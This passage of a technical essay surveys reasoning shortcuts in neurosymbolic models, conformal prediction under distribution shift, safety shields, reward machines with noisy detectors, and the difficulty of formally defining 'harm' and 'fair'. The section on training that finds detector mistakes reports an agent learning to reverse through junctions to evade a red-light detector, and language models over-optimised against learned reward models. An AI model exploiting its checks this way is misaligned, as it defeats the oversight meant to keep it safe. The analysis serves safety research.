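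The last cause is the network's flexibility. A network that processes the whole image can let either symbol depend on anything in it. Suppose instead that `pedestrian` can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and `red_light` only on whether there is a red light. The empty road forces both symbols to be false when their object is absent. A pedestrian alone then forces `pedestrian` to be true, and a red light alone does the same for `red_light`, so only the intended mapping remains. Researchers call this design *disentangled*. But the engineers first need to know which part of the image shows a person and which shows a traffic light. For real driving scenes, this takes boxes drawn by people or by another trained detector, as Marconato and colleagues note, so the concepts then come from the boxes as much as from the rule.

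### When answers do identify concepts

The main negative theorem generalises the driving example. If two combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping, then perfect answers on unlimited data don't determine which concepts the network learns. Changing the logic layer or the penalty can't avoid this. Fuzzy logic, the semantic loss and DeepProbLog all treat symbols the same way when each is definitely true or false, so they share the shortcuts that use only such values.

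There are positive theorems too. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network with the best possible answers has also learned the intended concepts. This includes networks that hedge between several mappings instead of committing to one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each image determines its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
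- The reasoning step never becomes more confident by mixing combinations that lead to different answers.

DeepProbLog satisfies the last assumption. If it gives an empty road and a pedestrian equal probability, it gives "stop" a probability of one half, which is worse than putting all the probability on the right combination. Fog can violate the first assumption, because an image doesn't determine whether a pedestrian is there if the fog is too thick for anyone to see one.

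Another result explains why DeepProbLog could learn to read digits from sums. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 that training on correct answers is enough to learn the correct concepts if the same network reads each object separately and the rule passes a simple test. A rule passes if giving every object the same value leads to a different answer for each value. Addition passes, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 have different sums. A rule that only checks whether two binary digits differ fails, because two zeros and two ones give the same answer. A network could then read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right.

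Their theorem also shows that, with k objects, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. Suppose a network reads 3 as 8 in a fraction ε of cases. When a sum contains two 3s, the network misreads both in about ε² of cases, and the test guarantees that those sums are wrong. With two objects, an answer error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error of around 10%, depending on the constants, so high answer accuracy is weaker evidence about concepts than it looks, even when there are no shortcuts.

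### Concept accuracy in experiments

The theorems establish that shortcuts exist, but trained networks might still not learn them. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on ordinary digit addition, with every possible pair of digits in the training data. They trained 30 networks with each of three methods, giving each network both digits at once, until the answers were nearly perfect. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog, 82.9% of those trained with a semantic loss and all of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks. Such a network can, for example, report the two digits in the wrong order, since this doesn't change the sum. When the networks had to read each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

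DeepProbLog therefore succeeded in the original demonstration partly because its design kept the digits separate. The rule of addition and the sums were not enough by themselves. This separation is easy when each digit has its own image, but it is hard for the objects in a street scene.

The same study compared scores for answers and concepts on harder tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

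| Task | Method | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 16 of 100 pairs in training | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Digit sums, another restricted set | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Digit products, same set | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Sums and products together | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
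| | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the first task, each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd ones. A network could swap the even digits with the odd ones and still get every sum right, and the concept scores near zero suggest that the networks did roughly this. They already processed each digit separately, so a disentangled design isn't enough when some digit combinations are missing from the training data.

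The driving result is harder to interpret because neither the answers nor the concepts are close to perfect. The low concept score probably reflects both shortcuts and ordinary mistakes. Still, labels raised the concept score by 21 points while the answers became slightly worse, which shows how little the two scores depend on each other. Many images in which the car could turn left were also labeled as if it couldn't, and the network learned these errors.

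In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) added sums one at a time to see when the concepts become correct. They began with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1, but the images of 2, 3 and 4 can still be read as (2,3,4), (3,2,3) or (4,1,2). Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended reading, (2,3,4). The table shows the percentage of digits each system read correctly.

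| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, which uses a logic solver | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix-based method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so the 41.1% in the first column is the score of a system that reads those two digits correctly and the other three wrongly. Adding one more sum nearly eliminated this reasoning shortcut for NeurASP. Any mapping that satisfies all four sums reads 0 and 1 correctly, so a system that scores 0.2% or 19.1% hasn't satisfied them, which is an ordinary training failure rather than a shortcut. The matrix-based method also reached only 68.3% when a single possible mapping was left, so a rule can determine the concepts even when training fails to learn them.

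In a second experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed the label "6" from the training data and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. With the semantic loss, the network learned never to classify the upside-down images as 9. This satisfied the rule every time, because its condition was never met, but the network recognised none of the 6s. Its overall accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without the rule. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognised 97.7% of the 6s with the same rule, and the matrix-based method recognised 92.3%, so the outcome also depends on how a system uses the rule in training.

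### Remedies and what they cost

The driving rule lets us compare remedies on the same scale. The last column gives the number of mappings each remedy would leave if it worked perfectly.

| Remedy | What engineers have to provide | Mappings left of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for one kind of "stop" scene | Concept labels for those images | 9 |
| Labels for every kind of scene | Concept labels for all combinations | 1 |
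| A second task | Correct answers under the emergency rule | 4 |
| Reconstruction | A network that can redraw the street | 6 |
| Disentangled design | A way to locate people and traffic lights | 1 |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples of each concept | 1 |
| Ensemble (BEARS) | Several trained networks | 27, with a warning |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts. Twenty true-or-false concepts have more than a million combinations. Labels for some combinations transfer to others only if the network is designed to keep the concepts separate.

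Adding a second task can take less work, because it requires only more answers, but the choice of task matters. Learning sums and products together gave nearly perfect concepts in the experiments above, but Marconato and colleagues show that shortcuts can survive if the second task is only to decide which digit is larger. They also report that nobody has a good general method for finding tasks that remove all the shortcuts. An engineer could look for rules that use each important symbol on its own, as the emergency rule does with `pedestrian`.

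Prototypes need the fewest labels. The network compares each image with a prototype of each concept, which is the average of a few labelled examples, and chooses the nearest. In theory this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling does, if images of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. Images of the digit 7 may well form one, but images of pedestrians are less likely to, because pedestrians may be near or far, alone or in a crowd, and partly hidden by parked cars.

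Remedies that fail alone can also work in combination. On the task with even and odd pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.1 with concept labels alone, and also with only a term that encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. Using both raised the score to 88.0, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2. With the semantic loss, the same combination raised the concept score only to 47.2. According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, which compares ten remedies, researchers have tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including labels and prototypes, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts there.

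If shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which of its symbols are doubtful. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains a small group of networks, usually five to ten, to give the right answers using concepts that differ as much as possible from one network to another. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. About half the networks output `pedestrian`, the rest output `red_light`, and all of them output `green_light`. The average is about 0.5 for each of the first two symbols and close to 1 for the third. An engineer can see that the training data did not determine what the first two mean and spend the labelling budget on those. In the ambulance, a cautious program could stop when the average for `pedestrian` is 0.5.

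A single network of the usual kind can't express this doubt without damaging its answers. If it outputs 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.5 for a red light, and the reasoning step treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though every network in the group was certain that the car should stop. Training therefore pushes a single network towards one confident mapping, whether or not that mapping is right. Agreement within a group doesn't prove that a mapping is right either, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

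### Do pretrained models already have the right concepts?

Defenders of the first view can reply that hardly anyone trains a detector from scratch now. A large vision model has learned from a huge number of captioned images, and the captions mention pedestrians and red lights in different contexts. The model probably has to represent the two separately to match images with captions. In effect, pretraining has already supplied concept labels and many additional tasks. Marconato and colleagues find this plausible for elementary concepts such as colour and shape, and they mention a game-playing system that avoided shortcuts by using pretrained shape detectors.

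The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the original claim, because the concepts now come from captions and the rule only uses them. Someone then has to test the pretrained model on labelled images to find out whether its concepts are the right ones. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which vision-language models misidentified some basic visual concepts. Newer models may well do better, but their error rates would still have to be measured, because the rule doesn't guarantee that they are low.

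Further training on answers alone doesn't necessarily correct the remaining errors. Suppose the pretrained detector misses a pedestrian in a scene where the driver stopped. Training has to make "stop" more probable, which it can do by raising the probability of either "pedestrian" or "red light". As the calculation with the semantic loss showed, it puts more pressure on whichever symbol is already more probable. The detector may therefore learn to report a red light in similar scenes, which improves its answers but makes its concept of a red light less accurate. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the pretrained detector fixed or by continuing to check its symbols against labels during training.

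Language models that write their own rules have a similar problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers asked models to invent both the concepts for a task and a program that used them. Some of the resulting symbols were poorly grounded even though the program was highly accurate. Marconato and colleagues see a resemblance to reasoning shortcuts but note that the existing theory doesn't cover this case, because there is no fixed rule to count from.

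### When the network learns the rule as well

Many concept bottleneck models also learn the step from concepts to answers. This extra freedom allows what Bortolotti and colleagues call *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which the answers are right but the concepts, the learned rule or both are wrong.

The driving example shows how much freedom the model gains. It can now choose any of the 16 ways to assign "stop" or "go" to the four pairs of symbols. If s of the pairs mean "stop", each of the three "stop" scenes can go to any of those s pairs, and the empty road to any of the other 4 − s. Adding up all the possibilities gives

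`4 × (1³ × 3) + 6 × (2³ × 2) + 4 × (3³ × 1) = 12 + 96 + 108 = 216`

where the factors 4, 6 and 4 count the ways to choose which pairs mean "stop". Eight of these solutions are harmless, because the model has only exchanged its two unnamed concepts or used 0 where people would use 1, and has adjusted its rule to match. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

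Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which the learned rule fails on new data. A model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. In training, it sees two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. It can learn to reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, for every training example. But when an even digit comes before an odd one, the result is −1, which isn't a valid answer. A system with the fixed rule of addition could also reduce the digits to 0 and 1, but it would classify the new pair correctly, because 0 + 1 is odd.

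Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a task with no definite joint shortcuts has none at all, as is true of ordinary shortcuts. Few tasks are likely to meet this condition. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, the usual remedies often failed to produce both the intended concepts and the intended rule. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate but leave the learned rule wrong. For example, a model might recognise every pedestrian correctly and still learn a rule that works only for the combinations in its training data.

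## Do measured error rates hold once the system is in use?

Labelled test images show whether a symbol means what its name suggests, and they also provide an error rate. Statistical guarantees assume that the detector's future errors will resemble the measured ones. Conformal prediction, for example, needs the calibration images and the new images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, nobody could tell which ones came later. If the calibration images all show sunny afternoons and the car is now driving through fog, the new images are easy to pick out. Such a difference between the data used to measure errors and the data a system encounters in use is called a distribution shift.

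### Coverage on new images

Coverage can fall far even when the new images look much like the old ones. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Other researchers later built two new test sets in the same style, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The experiment used ten classifiers trained on the original photographs, with a target coverage of 80%.

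| Calibration | Coverage on CIFAR-10.1 | Coverage on CIFAR-10.2 | Average classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 66.2% | 63.9% | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| New images, labelled by the classifier itself | 62.5% | 60.5% | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| The paper's own method, STPC | 91.8% | 87.9% | 2.32 / 2.14 |
| New images with true labels | 80.1% | 79.4% | 1.35 / 1.48 |

With the original calibration, the sets missed the true class in about 35% of cases instead of the target 20%. Calibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new collection restored coverage almost exactly. Using the classifier's own labels for the new images made coverage slightly worse, presumably because its mistakes then counted as correct answers. STPC, which also needs no true labels for the new images, met the target, but its sets were much larger than necessary.

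The small sets in the top row would be a problem for a shield. An average of 0.89 classes per set means at least 11% of the sets were empty. A conformal shield blocks only actions that are unsafe in some state in the set, so it would block nothing when the set is empty. But an empty set means no state looked probable enough to include, so engineers have to treat it as an alarm.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to how much damage it does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, derives an upper limit on coverage that falls as a model relies more heavily on a few of its inputs. Across the study's tasks, this reliance was only weakly correlated with the size of the shift (0.29, which could be chance). For example, a detector that recognises pedestrians mainly by their legs might cope with heavy rain but fail when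 more people start wearing long coats.

These measurements are of ordinary classifiers, but error rates for the symbols in rules can change in the same way. GAVEL's detectors, which read a language model's activations, raised far more false alarms on one collection of everyday conversations than in the main test.

### Rare cases behind a good average

Suppose a detector outputs a set of possible states for each image, and the set contains the true state in 95% of 10,000 test images. One hundred of the images show pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk, and the sets contain the true state for only half of these. These images account for 50 of the 500 misses, and coverage on the other 9,900 images is 95.5%. If the sets missed the true state in all 100 dusk images, overall coverage would still be 94.5%.

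The conformal guarantee applies only to overall coverage. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups, and that the coverage a user gets can also fall below the target when the calibration set is small.

A change in how often each kind of case occurs can expose the weakness. If dusk pedestrians rise from 1% to 20% of the images in winter, overall coverage falls to 86%, although the detector is as good as before on each kind of image. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this kind of change by mixing images from 26 domains in 100 proportions. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its coverage target in some mixtures, while the paper's three adaptive methods met it in all of them.

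The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that pedestrians at dusk get their own cut-off and larger sets. For 95% coverage, an engineer needs at least 19 labelled images from each group, and with exactly 19 the cut-off is the lowest of their probabilities. For 99.5% coverage, the minimum is 199. The 825 calibration images in the taxiing experiment would contain about eight from a group that makes up 1% of cases.

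Measuring coverage for a group also requires someone to think of that group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) measures coverage without naming groups by hand. It sorts images by how often an existing classifier was right about the 50 most similar ones. In one test, 10% of the images were distorted versions of the usual photographs. Every method covered 90% of the images overall, but standard conformal prediction covered too few of the images in groups where the classifier was unreliable. The paper's own methods did better on those groups without needing larger prediction sets on average. Sorting by similarity can still miss a group that is absent from the labelled images. If they include no pedestrians at dusk, the images most similar to such a scene may show empty roads, which the classifier gets right, so the scene would be grouped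 with images on which the classifier is reliable.

### Errors over a whole run

Coverage is a rate per reading, and a trip contains many readings. If each set contains the true state with probability c, and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n readings is

`1 − c^n`

If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 readings is 79% at 95% coverage, 26% at 99% and 14% at 99.5%. A miss does not always cause an accident. For example, if an aircraft at the left edge of the taxiway is heading straight but the set contains only "heading left", a right turn is safe in both cases. The next reading may also correct the error before it matters.

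Misses are unlikely to be independent, though. The woman in the dark coat looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses her once will probably miss her again. With 95% coverage, practically every run could contain a miss, or 5% of runs could consist entirely of misses and the rest contain none. In the second case, a run is much less likely to contain a miss, but a miss is more dangerous because no later reading corrects it.

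Engineers can bound the chance of at least one miss by adding the miss rates, without assuming that misses are independent. For thirty readings that each miss with probability 0.5%, that chance is at most 15%. Lowering the bound to 5% would require 99.83% coverage for each reading, which takes at least 599 calibration images and produces large prediction sets. In the taxiing experiment, a shield with 99% coverage got stuck too often to be useful.

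Shields that track a belief combine readings over time, which helps when errors are independent but can do harm when they aren't. Suppose a detector reports "clear" 98% of the time on a clear road and 2% of the time when a pedestrian is there, and the two situations are equally likely at first. One report of "clear" lowers the probability of a pedestrian to 2%, a second lowers it to 0.04%, and a third to less than 0.001%. But if darkness causes the same mistake every time, the later reports add no information, and the probability should stay at 2%. The interval shield of Scarbro and Mangal can make the same error, because its model assumes that each reading depends only on the current state. Its intervals leave some slack, but not enough for a mistake that is almost certain to repeat.

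### False symbols that stay in memory

The car's rule depends only on the present, so the car behaves correctly again as soon as the detector does. But many tasks require remembering earlier steps. A *reward machine* is an automaton, a set of stages connected by arrows, that tracks an agent's progress through a task and determines its reward. For "fetch coffee, then take it to the office", the arrow from the first stage to the second is labelled `coffee`. If the detector reports `coffee` by mistake, the machine moves to the second stage, and no arrow leads back. The robot then goes to the office without coffee, even if the detector's later readings are correct.

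Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways to track the stage with an unreliable detector:

- Round each symbol to true or false and follow the arrows.
- Keep a probability for each stage and update it as if all readings were independent.
- Train a network to estimate the stage directly from everything the agent has observed so far.

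In one game, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. One square contains pyrite, although the detector gives gold a probability of 0.6 there. The agent that rounded its symbols often dug in this square, counted the gold as found and went straight to the depot. The agent that assumed independence dug in the same squares again and again. In a square where the detector gives gold a probability of 0.3, its belief that it has gold after k digs is

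`1 − 0.7^k`

which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 30%. The third agent dug in several different squares, which really does improve its chances.

In another game, a robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see the kitchen from the hall. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had predicted what would happen if the robot treated each step in the hall as a new, independent one-in-three chance that a chore was done. After t steps, its belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps that is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three together, while the true chance that all three are done is 1 in 27. In the 2024 experiments, the robot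 stayed out of the kitchen, as predicted, and the chores remained undone.

The network that estimated the stage directly did about as well in every game as an agent that received the true symbols. However, it has to learn from data labelled with the true stages, and Li and colleagues used 2,000 episodes for each of the three larger games. It also works for only one task, so engineers need a new network for each new rule instead of reusing the same symbols.

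Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, studied agents that also had to learn the reward machine from experience. They used sensors that were 100%, 90% or 80% accurate, and in most of the main tests only the sensor for the first step of the task was noisy. An older method, ISA, treats every symbol as correct. It did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors, but with a noisy sensor it became much worse at fetching coffee and failed to learn a task that required visiting four places in order. Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each stage of the task. It solved all the office tasks when the noisy sensor was 90% accurate, and at 80% it did worse only on the four-place task.

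With 80% accuracy, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three places, but its performance fell somewhat with four and sharply with five. Parac and colleagues attribute the decline on longer sequences to a shortage of error-free examples to learn from. If each sighting is independently right with probability 0.8, about half of the runs with three sightings are free of errors, but only about a third of those with five.

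In one of their tests, where all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, agents with a correct, handwritten reward machine did worse than agents that had learned one. At every step there was a small probability that the sensors would falsely report both coffee and the office. Over an episode of up to 500 steps, these probabilities could add up until the program counted the task as finished and stopped too early. The learned machine accumulated them more slowly. Even a correct specification can therefore work badly when its symbols are unreliable.

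Keeping probabilities is a good way to avoid the problems of rounding. In the same task, rounding worked with a cut-off of 0.7 but failed completely with 0.9, because the sensors gave sightings a probability of only 80%, which never reached the cut-off. However, Prob-IRM assumes that repeated readings are independent, so a robot that stands still at the coffee machine raises its belief from 65% to 96% in three readings. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. Together with the kitchen game, this suggests that the harm from correlated errors depends heavily on the task.

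### How acting changes the data

A detector's average error rate depends on the situations it meets, which an agent's actions affect. Suppose its prediction sets contain the true position 98% of the time near the centre of a taxiway and 80% of the time near the edge. If five-sixths of the calibration images come from near the centre and the rest from near the edge, average coverage is 95%. With the same detector and weather, coverage is 98% for an aircraft that stays near the centre but falls towards 80% for one that keeps drifting to the edge.

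Scarbro and Mangal call this control-based shift. They distinguish it from deployment shift, which changes the error rates for a given state, as fog does. Their interval shield uses separate error rates for each state, which protects it from control-based shift only if the states are detailed enough. If "pedestrian on the crossing" covers both noon and dusk, the miss rate for that state will rise when a car starts driving in the evenings.

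The intervals give limited protection against changes in conditions after deployment, because their width reflects the number of test images and not the variety of conditions. If a detector missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in clear weather, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Its miss rate in fog could be 10%, far outside that interval. Collecting more clear-weather images would narrow the interval without accounting for fog.

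The evidence is mixed for changes that stay inside the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal used an optimiser to find the error rates within the intervals that made each shield fail most often. In TaxiNet, the envelope shield's failures rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 27% of runs, while the sampled-belief shield's failures rose by 8 points, to 34.5%. The envelope shield also became more cautious, and its rate of getting stuck rose by 13 points. With the perception data from the earlier conformal study, however, its failures rose by 7 points.

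The other response, suggested by Scarbro and colleagues, is to recalibrate repeatedly on the agent's own data. But each round changes the shield, which changes where the aircraft goes and therefore the data, so the process may never converge. A simulator can label the data automatically, but on a real road someone has to label it every round.

Fresh data from the agent also can't supply information that its sensors never receive. In the kitchen game and a traffic game, Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on data from the agent's own behaviour to rule out distribution shift as the cause of any failure. In the traffic game, the agent that rounded its symbols still learned to run red lights.

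### Training that finds the detector's mistakes

In the traffic game, the agent must drive through a junction to fetch a package and then return home. Its camera points forwards, so it can't see the traffic light when it crosses in reverse. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so the symbol for running a red light rounds to false whenever the agent reverses. The agent learned to reverse through the junction whatever the colour of the light, because this was faster than waiting.

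Suppose the light is red 40% of the time and 5% of the crossings in the test data are in reverse. If the detector is always right about forward crossings, it misses a violation in 2% of the test crossings. After training, every crossing is in reverse, and the detector misses a violation in 40% of them.

A probability of 0.4 would have been perfectly calibrated here, so the loophole comes from rounding it to "no". The two agents that kept probabilities waited for a green light. The rewards in this game depended on the true colour of the light, and the penalty was delayed until the agent got home. When the reward depends on the detector's output instead, training more directly rewards the agent for finding the detector's mistakes.

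Suppose a detector wrongly approves 2% of unsafe plans, and a planner considers 100 unsafe plans that would each save time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector approves at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 2% rate applies to an unsafe plan picked at random, but the planner picks whichever approved plan saves the most time. A planner that searches more widely is therefore more likely to find a mistake, even if the detector's error rate stays the same.

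Researchers have observed this pattern with learned rewards. Developers of language models often train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train another to write answers that the first model scores highly. If they train the second model for too long, the predicted score keeps rising while the answers get worse by independent measures.

Optimisation can also make errors rarer. In another of Li and colleagues' games, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a certain colour. The symbol for touching is least certain at the distance where a touch begins to count, but the agents could avoid that uncertainty by driving closer. Even the two cruder methods learned to solve the task, although they estimated the stage less accurately on random runs. Driving closer had little downside for the agents and made the true reward more certain, whereas waiting at a red light delayed the other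 agent.

The best way to address this threat is to retest the detector on the trained policy's behavior, using true labels that were not used in training. If the policy changes afterwards, the test has to be repeated, because the old error rate was measured on the old policy.

### Adjusting coverage during use

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the size of the sets as the system runs. The program keeps a current target α for the miss rate and updates it after every reading. For a long-run miss rate of 5%, a common form is

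`new α = α + η × (0.05 − miss)`

where `miss` is 1 if the latest set left out the true state and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises α by 0.0005, so 19 correct sets cancel out one miss. Once α falls to zero, the sets include every state and can't miss, so α can't keep falling. It can't keep rising either, because at 1 the sets are empty and always miss. The total of all the changes therefore stays within fixed limits, and over a long run the average miss rate has to approach 5%, however the data change.

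This is a strong result because it doesn't need exchangeable data, but it holds only over the long run. When the car enters a fog bank, the sets don't grow until after some misses. The rate is also an average, so it can hide frequent misses in one group.

The method depends on learning the truth soon after each prediction. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses it in a shield that predicts the system's next state, which can be compared with the actual state a moment later. The paper's safety bound still assumes that the adaptive procedure keeps the prediction error rate close to the chosen level.

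No such comparison is available for the symbol `pedestrian`. If the detector misses the woman in the dark coat and she steps back onto the kerb, the program counts the reading as correct. A car could check some of its earlier readings, since a doubtful shape at 60 metres is usually clear at 10, but this provides labels only for the people the car eventually detects.

### Alarms and fallback actions

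If a system can't correct its error rates in time, it may still be able to notice that they no longer apply. Zheng and colleagues, in their research agenda for learning-enabled physical systems, recommend that a detector report "unknown" when the conditions it was tested for no longer hold. If the car also stops whenever `unknown` is true, the premise about the detector becomes

`G(pedestrian_world → (pedestrian_detected ∨ unknown))`

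This is easier to satisfy than the original premise, because the detector can miss someone as long as the alarm is raised. But the alarm is usually another learned detector with its own error rates. Fog should be fairly easy to detect because it changes the whole image. A dark coat at dusk changes only a small part of an otherwise familiar street, so the detector and the alarm could easily both miss the woman wearing it.

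In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) suggest an arrangement called Simplex, in which a learned controller drives until a monitor detects a problem and a verified safe controller takes over. They also propose limiting the system to certain areas or asking a person for help, but they do not measure how well these responses work.

Engineers also have to decide how easily the fallback controller should trigger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that handles a bottle and uses a learned model to predict the probability of a spill. The researchers set the threshold using only runs that ended in a spill. For each run, they record the highest spill probability the model predicted for the movements that caused the spill. They can then choose a threshold at which, for example, 95% of such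 movements would trigger the fallback controller. Because this rate covers only dangerous movements, correct predictions on thousands of harmless ones can't raise it.

The guarantee still assumes that future spills resemble past ones, and calibrating a rate of 95% takes at least 19 spills. A laboratory can easily stage that many, but a carmaker can't stage real accidents with pedestrians and would have to use simulated ones, which may differ from real accidents.

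A fallback also has to be safe when it is needed. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and call for a person, but an aircraft about to touch down can't. Scarbro and colleagues regard a stuck shield as an early warning that continuing without a person would be risky, and they recommend measuring how often the shield gets stuck before deployment.

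## Can words such as "harm" and "fair" be defined formally?

Measuring a detector's error rate requires right answers to compare its outputs with. Whether a photograph shows a `pedestrian` nearly always has a right answer, which people can find by looking. But two careful people can know all the facts about a loan refusal and still disagree about whether it was fair. Sceptics about formal values think this problem is more fundamental than detector error, because even a perfect detector can only identify where a concept's boundary lies, and people may never have settled on a boundary for words like "harm" and "fair".

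### No vehicles in the park

The standard example from the philosophy of law is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Somebody has to decide whether the word applies to a debatable case, because facts don't come "neatly labeled, creased, and folded".

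A programmer might hope to settle the matter with a definition. Hart mentions three features that a judge could pick out from a standard vehicle: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person and it can propel itself. In logic:

`vehicle ↔ (runs_on_land ∧ carries_person ∧ self_propelled)`

| Object | Runs on land | Carries a person | Self-propelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |
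| Bicycle | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| Electric toy car with a child in it | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |
| Light aircraft landing on the grass | no | yes | yes | allowed |
| Ambulance answering a call | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |

Even if a detector reported all three features without error, the rule would still allow aircraft into the park and keep ambulances out. Hart regarded this way of choosing features as arbitrary. He wrote that logic shows what follows once someone has interpreted a word, but is "silent on how to classify particulars". A judge has to classify them in light of the rule's purpose.

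The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less settled than this. According to Schauer (2018), Fuller took Hart to believe that ordinary meaning fixes the core, and offered as a counterexample a military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep it out. An engineer could add `¬memorial` to the formula, but that would fix only this one case.

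### Vagueness and open texture

Some unclear words are easy to make precise. "Tall" is vague because it has no sharp boundary, but people can agree on one. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, suggest counting a man as tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. The number is arbitrary, but a program can apply it. Speed limits set a similar boundary for "too fast".

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have another kind of gap, which he called *open texture*. He wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Suppose chemists define gold by the light it emits when heated, and then discover a substance that passes every test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition was precise, but nobody had considered this case, so past use of the word doesn't determine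 whether the substance is gold.

The same thing has happened in practice with the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually raised it. Once medical technology allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child, there was no fact about which was the "real" mother. As Shapiro and Roberts note, a community can fill such a gap by deciding the new cases or coining terms like "gestational mother", but only after someone has thought of the case.

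Many philosophers exempt words like "gold" from open texture, Waismann's idea that a definition can't settle every possible case, because they think science discovers where natural substances begin and end. Even if they are right, the exemption doesn't cover "harm", which has no equivalent of an atomic number to fix its boundaries. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises another objection. It argues that Waismann didn't properly separate what a word's meaning leaves open from what people don't know. Engineers need this distinction because more data can fill a gap in knowledge but can't settle how far a word should extend.

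Vagueness is manageable if a rule only has to prevent something. Designers can count every disputed case as harm, so the system avoids harm wherever the boundary turns out to be. This approach fails if everyone overlooks a disputable case, or if either decision could wrong somebody, as with approving or refusing a loan.

### Changing only the protected attribute

"Fair" is a good test for the sceptics because researchers have given it exact definitions. One of the simplest is that changing only the protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex or race, must not change the decision. If f is the program that decides, a is the protected attribute and x is everything else in the application, the requirement is

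`for every x, a and a′: f(x, a) = f(x, a′)`

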